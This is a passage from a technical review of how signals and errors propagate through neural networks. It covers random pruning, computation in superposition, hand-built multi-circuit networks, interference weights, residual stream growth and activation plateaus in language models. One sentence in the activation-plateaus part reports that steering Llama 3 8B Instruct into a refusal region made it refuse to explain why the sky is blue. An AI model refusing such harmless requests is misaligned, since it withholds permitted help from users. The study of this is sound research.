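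In *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023) connect lottery tickets to the random masks from the start of this section. They draw a mask once, keep it fixed, and ask whether the remaining connections can represent a given target network if the weights can be chosen freely. For each connection in the target, at least one of k candidates has to survive. If each survives with probability p, all k are missing with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A 99% chance that at least one survives takes 7 candidates at p = 0.5 and 90 at p = 0.05. The network has to be wider by a factor proportional to 1/ln(1/(1 − p)), which is close to 1/p when p is small. They also proved that such randomly thinned networks still contain strong lottery tickets, and edge-popup found them about as well starting from a network with 80% of its connections missing as from a full one.

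A random mask therefore disrupts a network's existing computation much more than it limits what the network could compute with other weights. At p = 0.5, a masked network somewhat wider than the target can still represent the target with suitable weights, but the correlation calculation above shows that the original weights no longer produce the original signals.

### Chosen masks and narrow circuits

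A circuit differs from a random sample of weights in two ways that limit how far the calculations for random masks apply to it. First, a person or an algorithm chose its weights. The simplest rule is to keep the weights largest in magnitude. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest 50% hold 93% of the variance and the largest 5% hold 28%. In the 12-layer ReLU network without biases, the signal's mean square then falls to 41% at p = 0.5, compared with 0.02% for a random mask. At p = 0.05 it falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about a billion times what remains with a random mask.

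Choosing weights by their function helps more. A trained neuron might have 1,000 inputs, 100 of which together carry a feature and add up to a signal of 1. All 1,000 inputs also carry unrelated activity, which adds up to noise of root mean square 1. A random mask that keeps a tenth of the weights reduces the signal to 0.1 and the noise to 0.32, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1 to 0.32. If the mask instead keeps exactly the 100 relevant weights, which are also a tenth of the total, the noise falls to the same level but the signal stays at 1, so the ratio rises to 3.2.

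In trained networks, too, Saikumar and Varghese found that accuracy fell much further when they deleted weights at random than when they deleted the smallest ones. But as long as the surviving weights stayed unchanged, elaborate rules for choosing weights improved on choosing by size by at most two percentage points. The random-mask figures are best read as a warning about how generic deletion affects signal size, but they are a poor guide to how much a well-chosen circuit loses.

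The second difference is width. Hayou and colleagues put the error of the mean-field approximation on the order of 1/√N for N neurons, or about 3% for 1,000 neurons and 45% for five. Pruning effectively narrows a network even when all neurons remain, because each neuron receives fewer inputs. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetwork kept 0.17% of the weights, so if they were spread evenly, a neuron with 2,000 inputs would keep three or four.

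The errors also accumulate with depth. Consider a critical ReLU network without biases and with n neurons per layer. For a given signal, the values before ReLU in the next layer are independent normal variables with some variance v. Each neuron's squared output has mean v/2 and variance 5v²/4. The sum over n neurons therefore has mean nv/2 and variance 5nv²/4, and the variance divided by the squared mean is 5/n. Over L independent layers, the average of the squared sum, divided by the square of its average, becomes

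(1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n),

where the approximation holds for large n. The size of the fluctuations thus depends on depth divided by width. After 12 layers of 1,000 neurons, the mean square of the signal varies between random networks by about 25% of its average. With 50 neurons per layer the standard deviation is 1.5 times the average, and with five it is 64 times the average. The average itself never moves from its critical value. In the narrowest networks, a few enormous signals sustain it while most signals are tiny.

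A signal vanishes if all five neurons in a layer are off, which happens with probability 1/32. The chance that this happens in at least one of 12 layers is about one in three, and no rescaling can restore the signal. With 50 neurons per layer, the chance is negligible.

The relevant width is the number of values that carry the signal, which can be much larger than the number of components in the circuit. An attention head in GPT-2 small works with vectors of 64 numbers and writes to a residual stream of 768, so a chain of a few heads is not narrow in this sense, but a circuit of single neurons is. Whether five particular neurons pass a signal on depends on their individual weights and biases, and finding out requires running them on real inputs.

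## Networks built by hand to hold many circuits

A circuit in a trained network may share its neurons with many others, so running it on real inputs does not by itself show how much the others help or harm it. In a network built by hand, the designer knows which weights belong to which circuit and can calculate how one circuit would behave without the others. These networks prove that a network can hold many circuits in a particular way, but not that language models do so.

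### Storing features and computing with them

A layer with 1,000 neurons can hold only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is French") gets one of these directions, the layer can store more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active at once. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. With k active features in n dimensions, the noise is about √(k/n) of the signal, or 0.1 for 10 features in 1,000 dimensions.

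In computation in superposition, a network applies more nonlinear functions to its features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a network that computes the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. The AND is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. One ReLU neuron per pair would be enough, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when x and y are both 1.

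Their network needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it stays off unless at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If both are active, all these neurons are on. If only one is active, a neuron comes on only when another active feature is in its subset, which is rare when few features are active. The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, provided the inputs themselves are not in superposition.

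Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide layer with random weights allows much the same readout. A researcher who looks for an AND in a network's activations can therefore find one that no later layer uses, just as a search over masks can find a working subnetwork in an untrained network.

### Many circuits in one network

A design from 2025 extends this from single features to whole circuits with several layers. It puts T small circuits, each a ReLU network with d neurons per layer, into one large ReLU network with D neurons per layer. Td is greater than D, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the rest should output zero.

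The design divides the D neurons in each layer of the large network into d groups of D/d. A circuit's first neuron is assigned S neurons in the first group, its second neuron is assigned S in the second group, and so on. Each set of S neurons holds copies of the same value. Two circuits may share at most one neuron in any group. The weight matrix of the large network is a sum of T terms, one for each circuit. Each term averages the copies of each of the circuit's values in one layer, applies the circuit's weights, and writes the results to the circuit's assigned neurons in the next layer. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep sharing neurons.

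With T = 1,024, d = 8, D = 1,024 and z = 1, each layer has to hold 8,192 circuit neurons on 1,024 real ones, which are split into 8 groups of 128. A group of 128 neurons contains 8,128 pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair. Four copies use 6 pairs per circuit, or 6,144 in all, which is within the limit. Five copies would need 10,240, so S can be at most 4.

Sharing neurons causes embedding overlap error, in which the activity of an active circuit leaks into others. Two circuits share a neuron in a given group with probability S²d/D, here 1 in 8. When they do, one circuit's reading contains 1/S of the other's value. The mean squared leak is therefore (S²d/D)(1/S²) = d/D, and S cancels out. With z active circuits the typical error is

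√(zd/D),

which is 0.09 in the example if an active signal has size 1. More copies do not reduce this typical error, but they limit the worst case. A circuit unlucky enough to collide with all z active circuits has an error of about z/S.

Propagation error arises one layer later, when the weights act on values that already contain errors. An inactive circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights are still part of the matrix, so they turn any small error in those activations into a new value, some of which leaks into the other circuits. All T circuits contribute to propagation error, whereas only the z active ones cause overlap error. Propagation error is the larger of the two, but it cannot occur in layer 1, where the inputs are still clean, so experiments on networks with only one computing layer can miss it.

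### Two laws of error growth

Suppose that nothing removes errors, and that every circuit has an error of size ε. Each of the T circuits adds about (d/D)ε² to the mean squared error of every other circuit at the next layer. The sum is (Td/D)ε², so the error itself grows by a factor of

√(Td/D)

per layer. In the example this is √8, or about 2.8. Since Td must exceed D for superposition to be worthwhile, the factor is always above 1. Its square plays the same role for errors as χ₁ does for small differences in a random network, although the literature on superposition does not make this comparison. A network that holds more circuit neurons than real ones is chaotic with respect to its own errors, unless something suppresses them.

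The design suppresses them with the flat part of ReLU. It requires that a small error in an inactive circuit leave all of that circuit's neurons off at the next layer, which a negative bias can ensure. The noise in inactive circuits then disappears at each layer, and only the fresh overlap error of √(zd/D) replaces it. An active circuit cannot clean itself this way, because a neuron that lets its signal through also lets noise through. At each layer from the second on, it receives the inactive circuits' overlap error, multiplied by √(Td/D), which comes to √(zTd²/D²). These contributions are roughly independent, so their squares add up, and the error at layer l is about

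√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

The two laws give the following values for the example. They leave out constant factors that depend on the circuits.

| Layer | Typical error without suppression | Error in the active circuit with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 (inactive circuits only) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.50 |

Without suppression, the noise is twice as large as the signal by layer 4. Suppression would keep the noise smaller than the signal until layer 17.

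Suppression works only if each circuit uses a small share of the neurons. In the example, the active circuit uses 32 of 1,024, so noise can pass through about 3% of the layer. If it used half of them, noise from every other circuit could pass through half of the layer. In the first version of the design, from 2024, this calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, and errors under that scheme grow too much with depth. Correcting the calculation did not change the conclusion about capacity.

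### How many circuits fit

For the error to stay below the signal, zTd²/D² has to be small, so T can be at most about D²/(zd²). Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input, rather than on average, lowers the limit to about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithms. Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the limit essentially means that the circuits together cannot have more weights than the network that holds them. A layer can store far more circuits than it can run. Doubling D allows about four times as many circuits to run, but it roughly squares the number that the layer could store without computing anything.

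A different argument leads to nearly the same limit without assuming any particular design. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, count how many tasks the parameters must distinguish. Suppose a network of fixed shape must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, with its parameters determining which one. There are 1,000! orders, so the parameters need about 8,500 bits to specify one. For this task and for pairwise ANDs, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound holds for any activation function and for networks that make errors on some inputs. This is strong evidence that the limit comes from the number of parameters and not just from this way of sharing neurons.

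Theoretical capacity is a poor guide to practical capacity, though. A hand-coded test from December 2025 put 557 circuits of width 4 into a network of width 1,000, with 6 copies of each circuit neuron. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle five times in a row, but only if its on-indicator (1 for active circuits, 0 for others) was on. Rotations without this condition would not have worked, because they pass on small errors that inactive circuits are required to suppress.

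With one active circuit, the growth law gives an error of about 0.19 at layer 5, but the average circuit did better than guessing for only four rotations. With more circuits active, it did so for only three. All 557 circuits did better than guessing for two rotations when one was active, and for one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

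Each on-indicator passed through a step function that erased errors below 0.25. The network failed because larger errors got through and switched on neurons of inactive circuits, which let in more noise and switched on still more neurons. The growth law assumes that this never happens. Its predictions held in these tests only while T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004. At this width and circuit size, that limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing any neurons. The safe number of circuits grows with the square of the width. In the example with 1,024 circuits, T(d/D)² is 0.0625, so by this standard it would fail too.

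### Other ways to stop errors

Hänni and colleagues follow each layer that computes ANDs with an error-correction layer, which returns the same features with their accumulated interference divided by a large factor. This doubles the depth but stops the interference from growing exponentially, as they expect it would otherwise. A network of width n can then imitate logic circuits with about n^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, at any depth that is polynomial in the number of features. It may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

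The features in this construction are all binary, which makes errors much easier to correct. A layer can push 0.1 back to 0 and 0.9 back to 1. A rotated vector can take any value, so a layer can't distinguish a vector with a small error from a slightly different correct vector. This is why the rotation network could correct errors in its on-indicators but not in its vectors.

Adler and Shavit also use yes-or-no features, but they remove the error completely. They store m features on n neurons by connecting each feature to a random set of neurons, and read each one back by averaging over its set. An active feature reads as 1 and an inactive one as a small value, so thresholding at 1/2 recovers the features exactly. To compute an AND, they send both of its inputs to the same random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and subtract 1. The noise on each neuron stays below 1/4, so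 a few more ReLU steps reduce it to 0. The next layer starts without noise, so the network can have any depth.

Adler and Shavit's construction takes about √m·log m neurons to compute m ANDs, compared with about m^(2/3) for Hänni and colleagues. But these formulas are a poor guide to networks of realistic size. For a million ANDs, m^(2/3) is 10,000, while √m·log m is about 14,000 with natural logarithms, and both formulas leave out constants. The basic version of Adler and Shavit's construction also assumes that at most two features are active at once. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that includes 2ᵛ, which is about a million for v = 20.

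If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can run circuits of any kind with zero error. This construction divides the D neurons into blocks of d and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks. The signal alternates between the two blocks from layer to layer, through weights used only for that pair. Extra neurons carry a code for the pair, which puts a large negative bias on every block except the one that should be active at that layer. With D = 1,024 and d = 8, there are 128 blocks and 16,384 ordered pairs, so the network can hold 16,384 circuits. This requires 135 extra neurons and two extra layers. A test of that many random circuits on a slightly wider version covered only one layer.

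The argument for insisting on zero error is that neural networks tend to have enormous Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge any small change to its input. Noise that is harmless on average could therefore grow greatly in some directions, and formulas that omit constants cannot rule this out. The rotation network supports this concern because it broke down at less than 1% of its theoretical capacity. A weakness of the block construction, however, is that its input already contains the code for the right circuit, whereas a language model has to work out which circuits to use as it goes along.

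### Average and worst-case guarantees

What counts as a small error also affects how wide a network has to be. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study a single layer that reads the AND of every pair of m features from one stored vector, with k features active. Each output is 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They calculate how many dimensions the vector needs under two standards. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero. The other requires only that all outputs be right with a probability approaching 1. When m is enormously larger than k, they find:

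| Standard | Threshold halfway between the two answers | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| All outputs right with high probability | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |

The standards differ because outputs share features. If the reading of one active feature is unusually high, a huge number of pairs that include it can be wrong at once. A few cases with very many errors then dominate the average. In one setting, all 4,096 simulated draws were free of errors, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

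Both standards assume that the active features are selected at random. If an opponent who knows the stored directions chooses the active features, the interference can all point the same way, and the vector needs on the order of k² ln m dimensions. For 100 active features, this is 100 times as many as in the random case, up to constants. Depth adds difficulty because a later layer has to store the outputs it reads. Ten active features produce 45 active pairs, and those produce 990 pairs of pairs. Li and colleagues give a width that is sufficient for several layers, but no sharp threshold.

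A circuit's average error therefore doesn't show how reliable the circuit is. In the rotation network, the average circuit kept working for longer than the worst one. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the average error was very high even though nearly every run was perfect.

### Interference weights

Sharing neurons also makes the weights hard to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the matrix WᵀW contains the effective weight from each feature to every other feature. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but 100 directions in 20 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so unrelated features also get nonzero weights between them. These interference weights affect the output but do nothing useful.

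When Olah and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the useful weights were similar but the interference weights were not. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds overlapped in size, so removing small weights would not separate them. Olah and colleagues discuss defining an interference weight either as the difference between the actual weight and the one a network with enough room would have, or as a weight whose removal does not increase the loss.

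*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrites the model as about 331 million "virtual" weights between interpretable parts, such as tokens, positions and learned features. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The harm is limited because other paths outweigh its effect.

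Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. The weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed further down the ranking. About 48% of a random sample had a helpful average effect. So even in a tiny model, a list of connections between features is not yet a circuit.

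The same model also shows what the rest of a network can contribute. It correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The top completion is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" gets the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high. Any one path on its own would give a wrong answer, because the other paths' scores would no longer correct its interference.

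### Deleting the other circuits

The effect of isolating a circuit depends on exactly what gets deleted. None of the works above calculates this effect, but it can be calculated from the equations of the shared-neuron design, as is done here.

The cleanest way to delete the other circuits is to subtract their terms from the weight matrix. The remaining circuit then computes its function exactly at every depth. By this test it is a standalone circuit, and it works better alone than in the full network. But a researcher studying a trained network does not know the terms, so cannot subtract them.

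Zero ablation removes whole neurons instead. If only one circuit is active and suppression works, all neurons outside it are already zero, so ablating them changes nothing and the circuit would get a perfect faithfulness score. Its error at layer 2 would still be 0.25, because the noise travels through the circuit's own 32 neurons, along weight contributions from other circuits. In the example, each weight between two of these neurons includes, on average, a contribution from one other circuit, about as large as the circuit's own. A mask that keeps or deletes whole weights cannot separate the two contributions.

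If several circuits are active, ablating the neurons outside one of them reduces the error, because it removes the other circuits' activity. By the growth law, the error falls by a factor of √z, where z is the number of active circuits. With four active circuits, it would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 at layer 2.

Isolating a circuit can also remove the parts that control noise. In the rotation network, each on-indicator needs two ReLU neurons, which together make a step that is flat around 0 and around 1, so small errors vanish. A single neuron computing ReLU(2x − 1) also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it doubles any error in an active indicator. An error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 in six layers. A circuit search that scored neurons on clean inputs could easily discard this error correction, because it makes no difference without noise.

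In the block construction, all circuits share the code neurons, which silence the other blocks and supply the biases that the active circuit needs. Keeping only the circuit's own blocks and the weights between them removes the noise but also the biases, so the circuit computes the wrong function. Keeping the code neurons as well makes the circuit exact again.

Deleting part of a network can cause larger errors than deleting none of it. Suppose a search removes half of the circuits in the example and all of the noise suppression. Errors then double at every layer, since √(512 × 8/1,024) = 2, whereas in the full network they grow only slowly. Without suppression, errors stop growing only when fewer than 128 of the 1,024 circuits remain. A small circuit may therefore work alone, and a large one may work inside the full network, while a network pruned to a size in between fails.

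These networks contain no LayerNorm, so the calculations leave out the change of scale that deletion causes in a transformer. The calculations also treat circuits as independent. If one circuit uses another's output, deleting the other circuit removes an input the first one needs, not just noise.

### Whether training finds such solutions

Braun and colleagues proposed a simple test in 2025. A network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which are active at once. Without superposition, it could compute at most 50 of them. Their trained network did better than that, which suggested that it computed in superposition.

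Bhagat and colleagues dispute this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network's skip connection slightly mixed the inputs, and this mixing carried over into its training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. The network had apparently learned to predict the mixing rather than compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

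In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the skip connection and changed the loss. Under the usual squared error, their network learned 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50. When they used the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 1/28 of what the network would get by ignoring half the inputs. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect.

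They then worked out how the network does it. Each input switches on a set of 5 to 7 neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer identifies the input by its codeword. To check this, they moved one input's activation values onto a second input's codeword, and the output always switched to the second input. A network built by hand from such codewords, with only three adjustable numbers, had a loss just 12% higher than the trained one.

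This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, and the solution resembles the random codes Hänni and colleagues proposed. The earlier disagreement concerned a different training setup, so both findings can be right. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the debate as being about how a trained network decodes its features. Adler and Shavit say later work also found their output channels in small trained networks. But training does not always produce the sparse designs of the theory. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), Newgas trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits.

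The number of layers may partly explain the difference. A one-layer network has no propagation error, so there is less benefit to confining each circuit to a few neurons. In preliminary experiments with one-layer toy networks, circuits spread over many neurons when the inputs were clean and used few when the inputs contained noise like that in a deeper layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper trained networks compute in superposition and whether they develop anything like error-correction layers, though Hänni and colleagues mention weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small.

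Language models may also need less superposition than these designs allow. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could answer both with the same neurons instead of two independent circuits. Very early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 small into independent parts have rarely found more parts than there are neurons in a layer. If later work confirms this, interference between circuits is a smaller problem than in the networks described here, but circuits that share computation are harder to remove one at a time.

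## Measurements of signals inside trained language models

Training correlates a model's weights, so averages over random weights may no longer describe its signals accurately. Measurements in trained language models differ from the random-weight theory in two main ways. The residual stream grows faster than it would with random weights, and later layers suppress small errors instead of passing all changes on equally.

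### Growth of the residual stream

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream at every layer of several language models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the length grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or 4.9-fold in total. In a random pre-norm network, where every block adds the same amount to the mean square, it would grow only about 2.6-fold over the same layers. The stream of GPT-2 small grows faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models it shrinks at some layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports total growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses.

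This growth is puzzling because LayerNorm gives every block an input of the same size. Heimersheim and Turner considered two possible causes. Later blocks may have weights that produce larger outputs, or some property of the input that LayerNorm does not change, such as the number of features the input combines, may make a block's output larger.

Their evidence favours the first cause. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices that determine what attention heads write grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed the MLPs random inputs of a fixed size, the outputs also grew at the observed rate, at least from layer 30 to layer 43. But the random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs did and produced much larger outputs, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate.

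Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth is useful because it replaces deletion. To erase an old vector from the stream, a block has to write its exact negative, but the block receives only the normalized stream, which doesn't include the vector's original length. It is easier to write new information 4.5% larger, so that the old information gradually becomes small by comparison. The stream behaves differently at the first position of a text, where its content is always the same and a block could learn the length needed to cancel it.

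An early component whose output stays fixed in size therefore loses influence even if nothing erases it. Suppose a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 XL writes a vector one fifth as long as the stream. By layer 41 the vector is only 4% as long as the stream, and LayerNorm passes it on at that reduced size. If the query and key at layer 41 both depend on this vector, the resulting attention score is about 1/24 of what the same weights would have produced at layer 5. A later component that relies on the vector needs larger weights to compensate.

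Those larger weights become a problem when the circuit runs on its own. If the components that made the stream grow are gone, the early vector can reach layer 41 up to 4.9 times larger than the size the weights there were trained for. This follows from how LayerNorm works, but Heimersheim and Turner do not test it. One constant could correct the average, but not every token. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream's length differs between tokens and that normalization discards it. A layer can therefore match the length only on average, so its output is too small for some tokens and too large for others.

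### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the growing stream makes late blocks nearly useless. A pre-norm block adds f(LN(x)) to the stream x, so its derivative is

I + (derivative of f) × (derivative of LN).

LayerNorm divides by the scale σ, so its derivative contains a factor of 1/σ. In a trained 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output reached 175, so σ was about 13. At that scale, LayerNorm makes a small change to the stream about 13 times smaller as it enters the next block. If the derivative of f is no larger than in earlier blocks, the second term of the block's derivative almost vanishes, and the whole derivative is close to the identity matrix.

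The argument assumes that weights are of similar size at every depth, which is hard to reconcile with exponential growth. Heimersheim and Turner prove that if the stream becomes 4.5% longer at a layer, that layer's outputs must together be at least 4.5% as long as the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the larger outputs of later layers therefore offset much of the effect of the larger divisor. Sun and colleagues' own formula multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + 1/σ per layer, which implies quadratic rather than exponential growth.

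Late blocks still approach the identity if the stream grows faster than their outputs do. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the length of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio stayed roughly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. They suggest weight decay as a reason, since this common training penalty on large weights discourages later layers from producing outputs that grow with the stream.

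Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that LayerNorm's placement matters. They trained two small models that differed only in this placement. In the pre-norm model, they could remove most single layers after the first with almost no loss in performance. In the post-norm model, they could do this with the early layers but not the late ones.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-norm models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers, then replaced each layer in turn with the linear function that best approximated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

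| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Weak layers | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures, with the effective share falling from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, but the trend is the same. Extra depth helped less and less, though the deepest model still had the largest number of effective layers and the best predictions.

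Lower variance does not by itself make layers useful. Muhtar and colleagues found that moderate weight decay reduced the variance and raised the effective share from 0.75 to 0.81. Stronger weight decay reduced the variance further, but the effective share fell to 0.69, and at the strongest setting the model failed altogether. Muhtar and colleagues call their theory qualitative because it leaves out correlations between heads and how weights and activations adapt to each other during training.

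Researchers also disagree about LayerNorm Scaling, the remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues, which multiplies the output of LayerNorm at layer l by 1/√l. In their experiments it cut the final variance from 175 to about 25, and it lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50 after training on 20 billion tokens. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and found no such benefit. The loss was 1.97 with the scaling and 1.96 without, and the scaled model used its late layers less than the ordinary one. Faster learning early in training does not explain Sun and colleagues' result, because their scaled 7-billion-parameter model learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary one at first and overtook it later. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with LayerNorm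 Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

Kapl and colleagues had more success with growing a model during training. The method starts with a few layers and repeatedly inserts copies of layers from the middle, which then develop separately. On a variable-tracking test, an ordinary 24-layer model's accuracy was close to its final value by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. One grown model also solved 18.6% of arithmetic word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. All these models use pre-norm, so how much the late layers contribute must also depend on the training procedure.

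### Can a circuit leave out weakly used layers?

A layer can have little effect on later layers and still matter for the model's prediction. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half. But the late layers were just as important as the early ones for predicting the current token, though far less important for predicting future tokens. Each late layer apparently makes its own adjustment to the current prediction, and later layers don't build on it.

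One would expect this pattern if late blocks act as parallel shallow networks. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) derives a similar tendency for random pre-norm networks, where the block's contribution to the Jacobian shrinks with depth relative to the skip connection's. A circuit search that looks for chains of components would tend to miss layers that act in parallel, even though removing them can change the output.

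The damage from removing a layer also depends on the test. Sun and colleagues removed single late layers from several large models with little loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) instead tested models on written solutions, and removing certain single layers sharply reduced their scores in mathematics and programming. These layers differed between models and tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that mathematical reasoning depends strongly on middle and deep layers. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest, so many small errors leave it unchanged, while a written solution can fail at any step.

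A layer that is "weak" in Muhtar and colleagues' sense may still do something. They replaced the layer with a linear function fitted to it, and a linear function can still move a signal into a direction that the next layer uses. Small effects below their threshold could also compound. If removing each of 14 weak layers raised the loss by 9%, and the effects multiplied, removing all of them would more than triple the loss.

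Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suspect that language models have the same kind of redundancy as Veit and colleagues' image classifiers, which would explain why they tolerate the loss of one layer. That redundancy doesn't help if the parts that could compensate for the lost layer are removed too. It is therefore reasonable to try removing weak layers from a circuit, but only a test of the complete circuit on its own task can show that they were unnecessary.

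### Activation plateaus

Trained models also tolerate small changes to their activations. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took two prompts that differed only in the last token, recorded an early activation for each, and moved gradually from one activation to the other. At each step they ran the rest of GPT-2 Large and measured how far its output was from the two original outputs. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The stretches where the output hardly changes are called activation plateaus.

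Plateaus become flatter and the boundaries between them sharper as more layers separate the change from the measurement. The plateaus come from the MLPs. When Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLP outputs at their averages over all steps, the plateaus disappeared, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and rose steeply at the boundary.

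Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that training creates these regions. Randomly initialized models had none, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions and led to different next tokens.

A trained model shrinks most small changes and magnifies the few that cross a boundary between regions. A network with dynamical isometry would instead keep every small change close to its original size. The trained model also differs from a random network in the ordered phase, where all inputs converge on one vector. In the trained model, inputs converge within separate regions, and dissimilar prompts stay apart.

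An average such as χ₁ can hide this. For example, a network might shrink changes tenfold along 90% of a path between two activations and stretch them 9.1-fold along the remaining 10%. The path would keep its total length, but the mean squared factor would be 8.3, which makes the network look chaotic even though it suppresses errors at nine tenths of the points on the path.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added an unrelated vector to the residual stream and tracked the resulting error through later layers. The stream's component along that vector decayed exponentially over those layers, and the stream turned back towards its original direction.

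In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared natural activations, recorded on real text, with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Pairs of natural activations lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while pairs of synthetic ones generally shared a basin. The stream usually grew when it started from a natural activation, but at many layers it shrank when it started from a synthetic one. At the best layer for each model, a random natural activation had a higher growth rate than a random synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. After several more layers, the growth rate of the synthetic activations approached the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

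Basins also affect behaviour. Moving a single activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct into a region associated with refusals made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

The comparison with synthetic activations is relevant to circuit tests, though Finlayson and colleagues did not examine circuits. An ablated stream is also synthetic, because no prompt would have produced that combination of averages and real outputs. Even if each number has a typical size, the remaining layers may process the whole vector differently from natural ones.

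### Sensitivity to particular features

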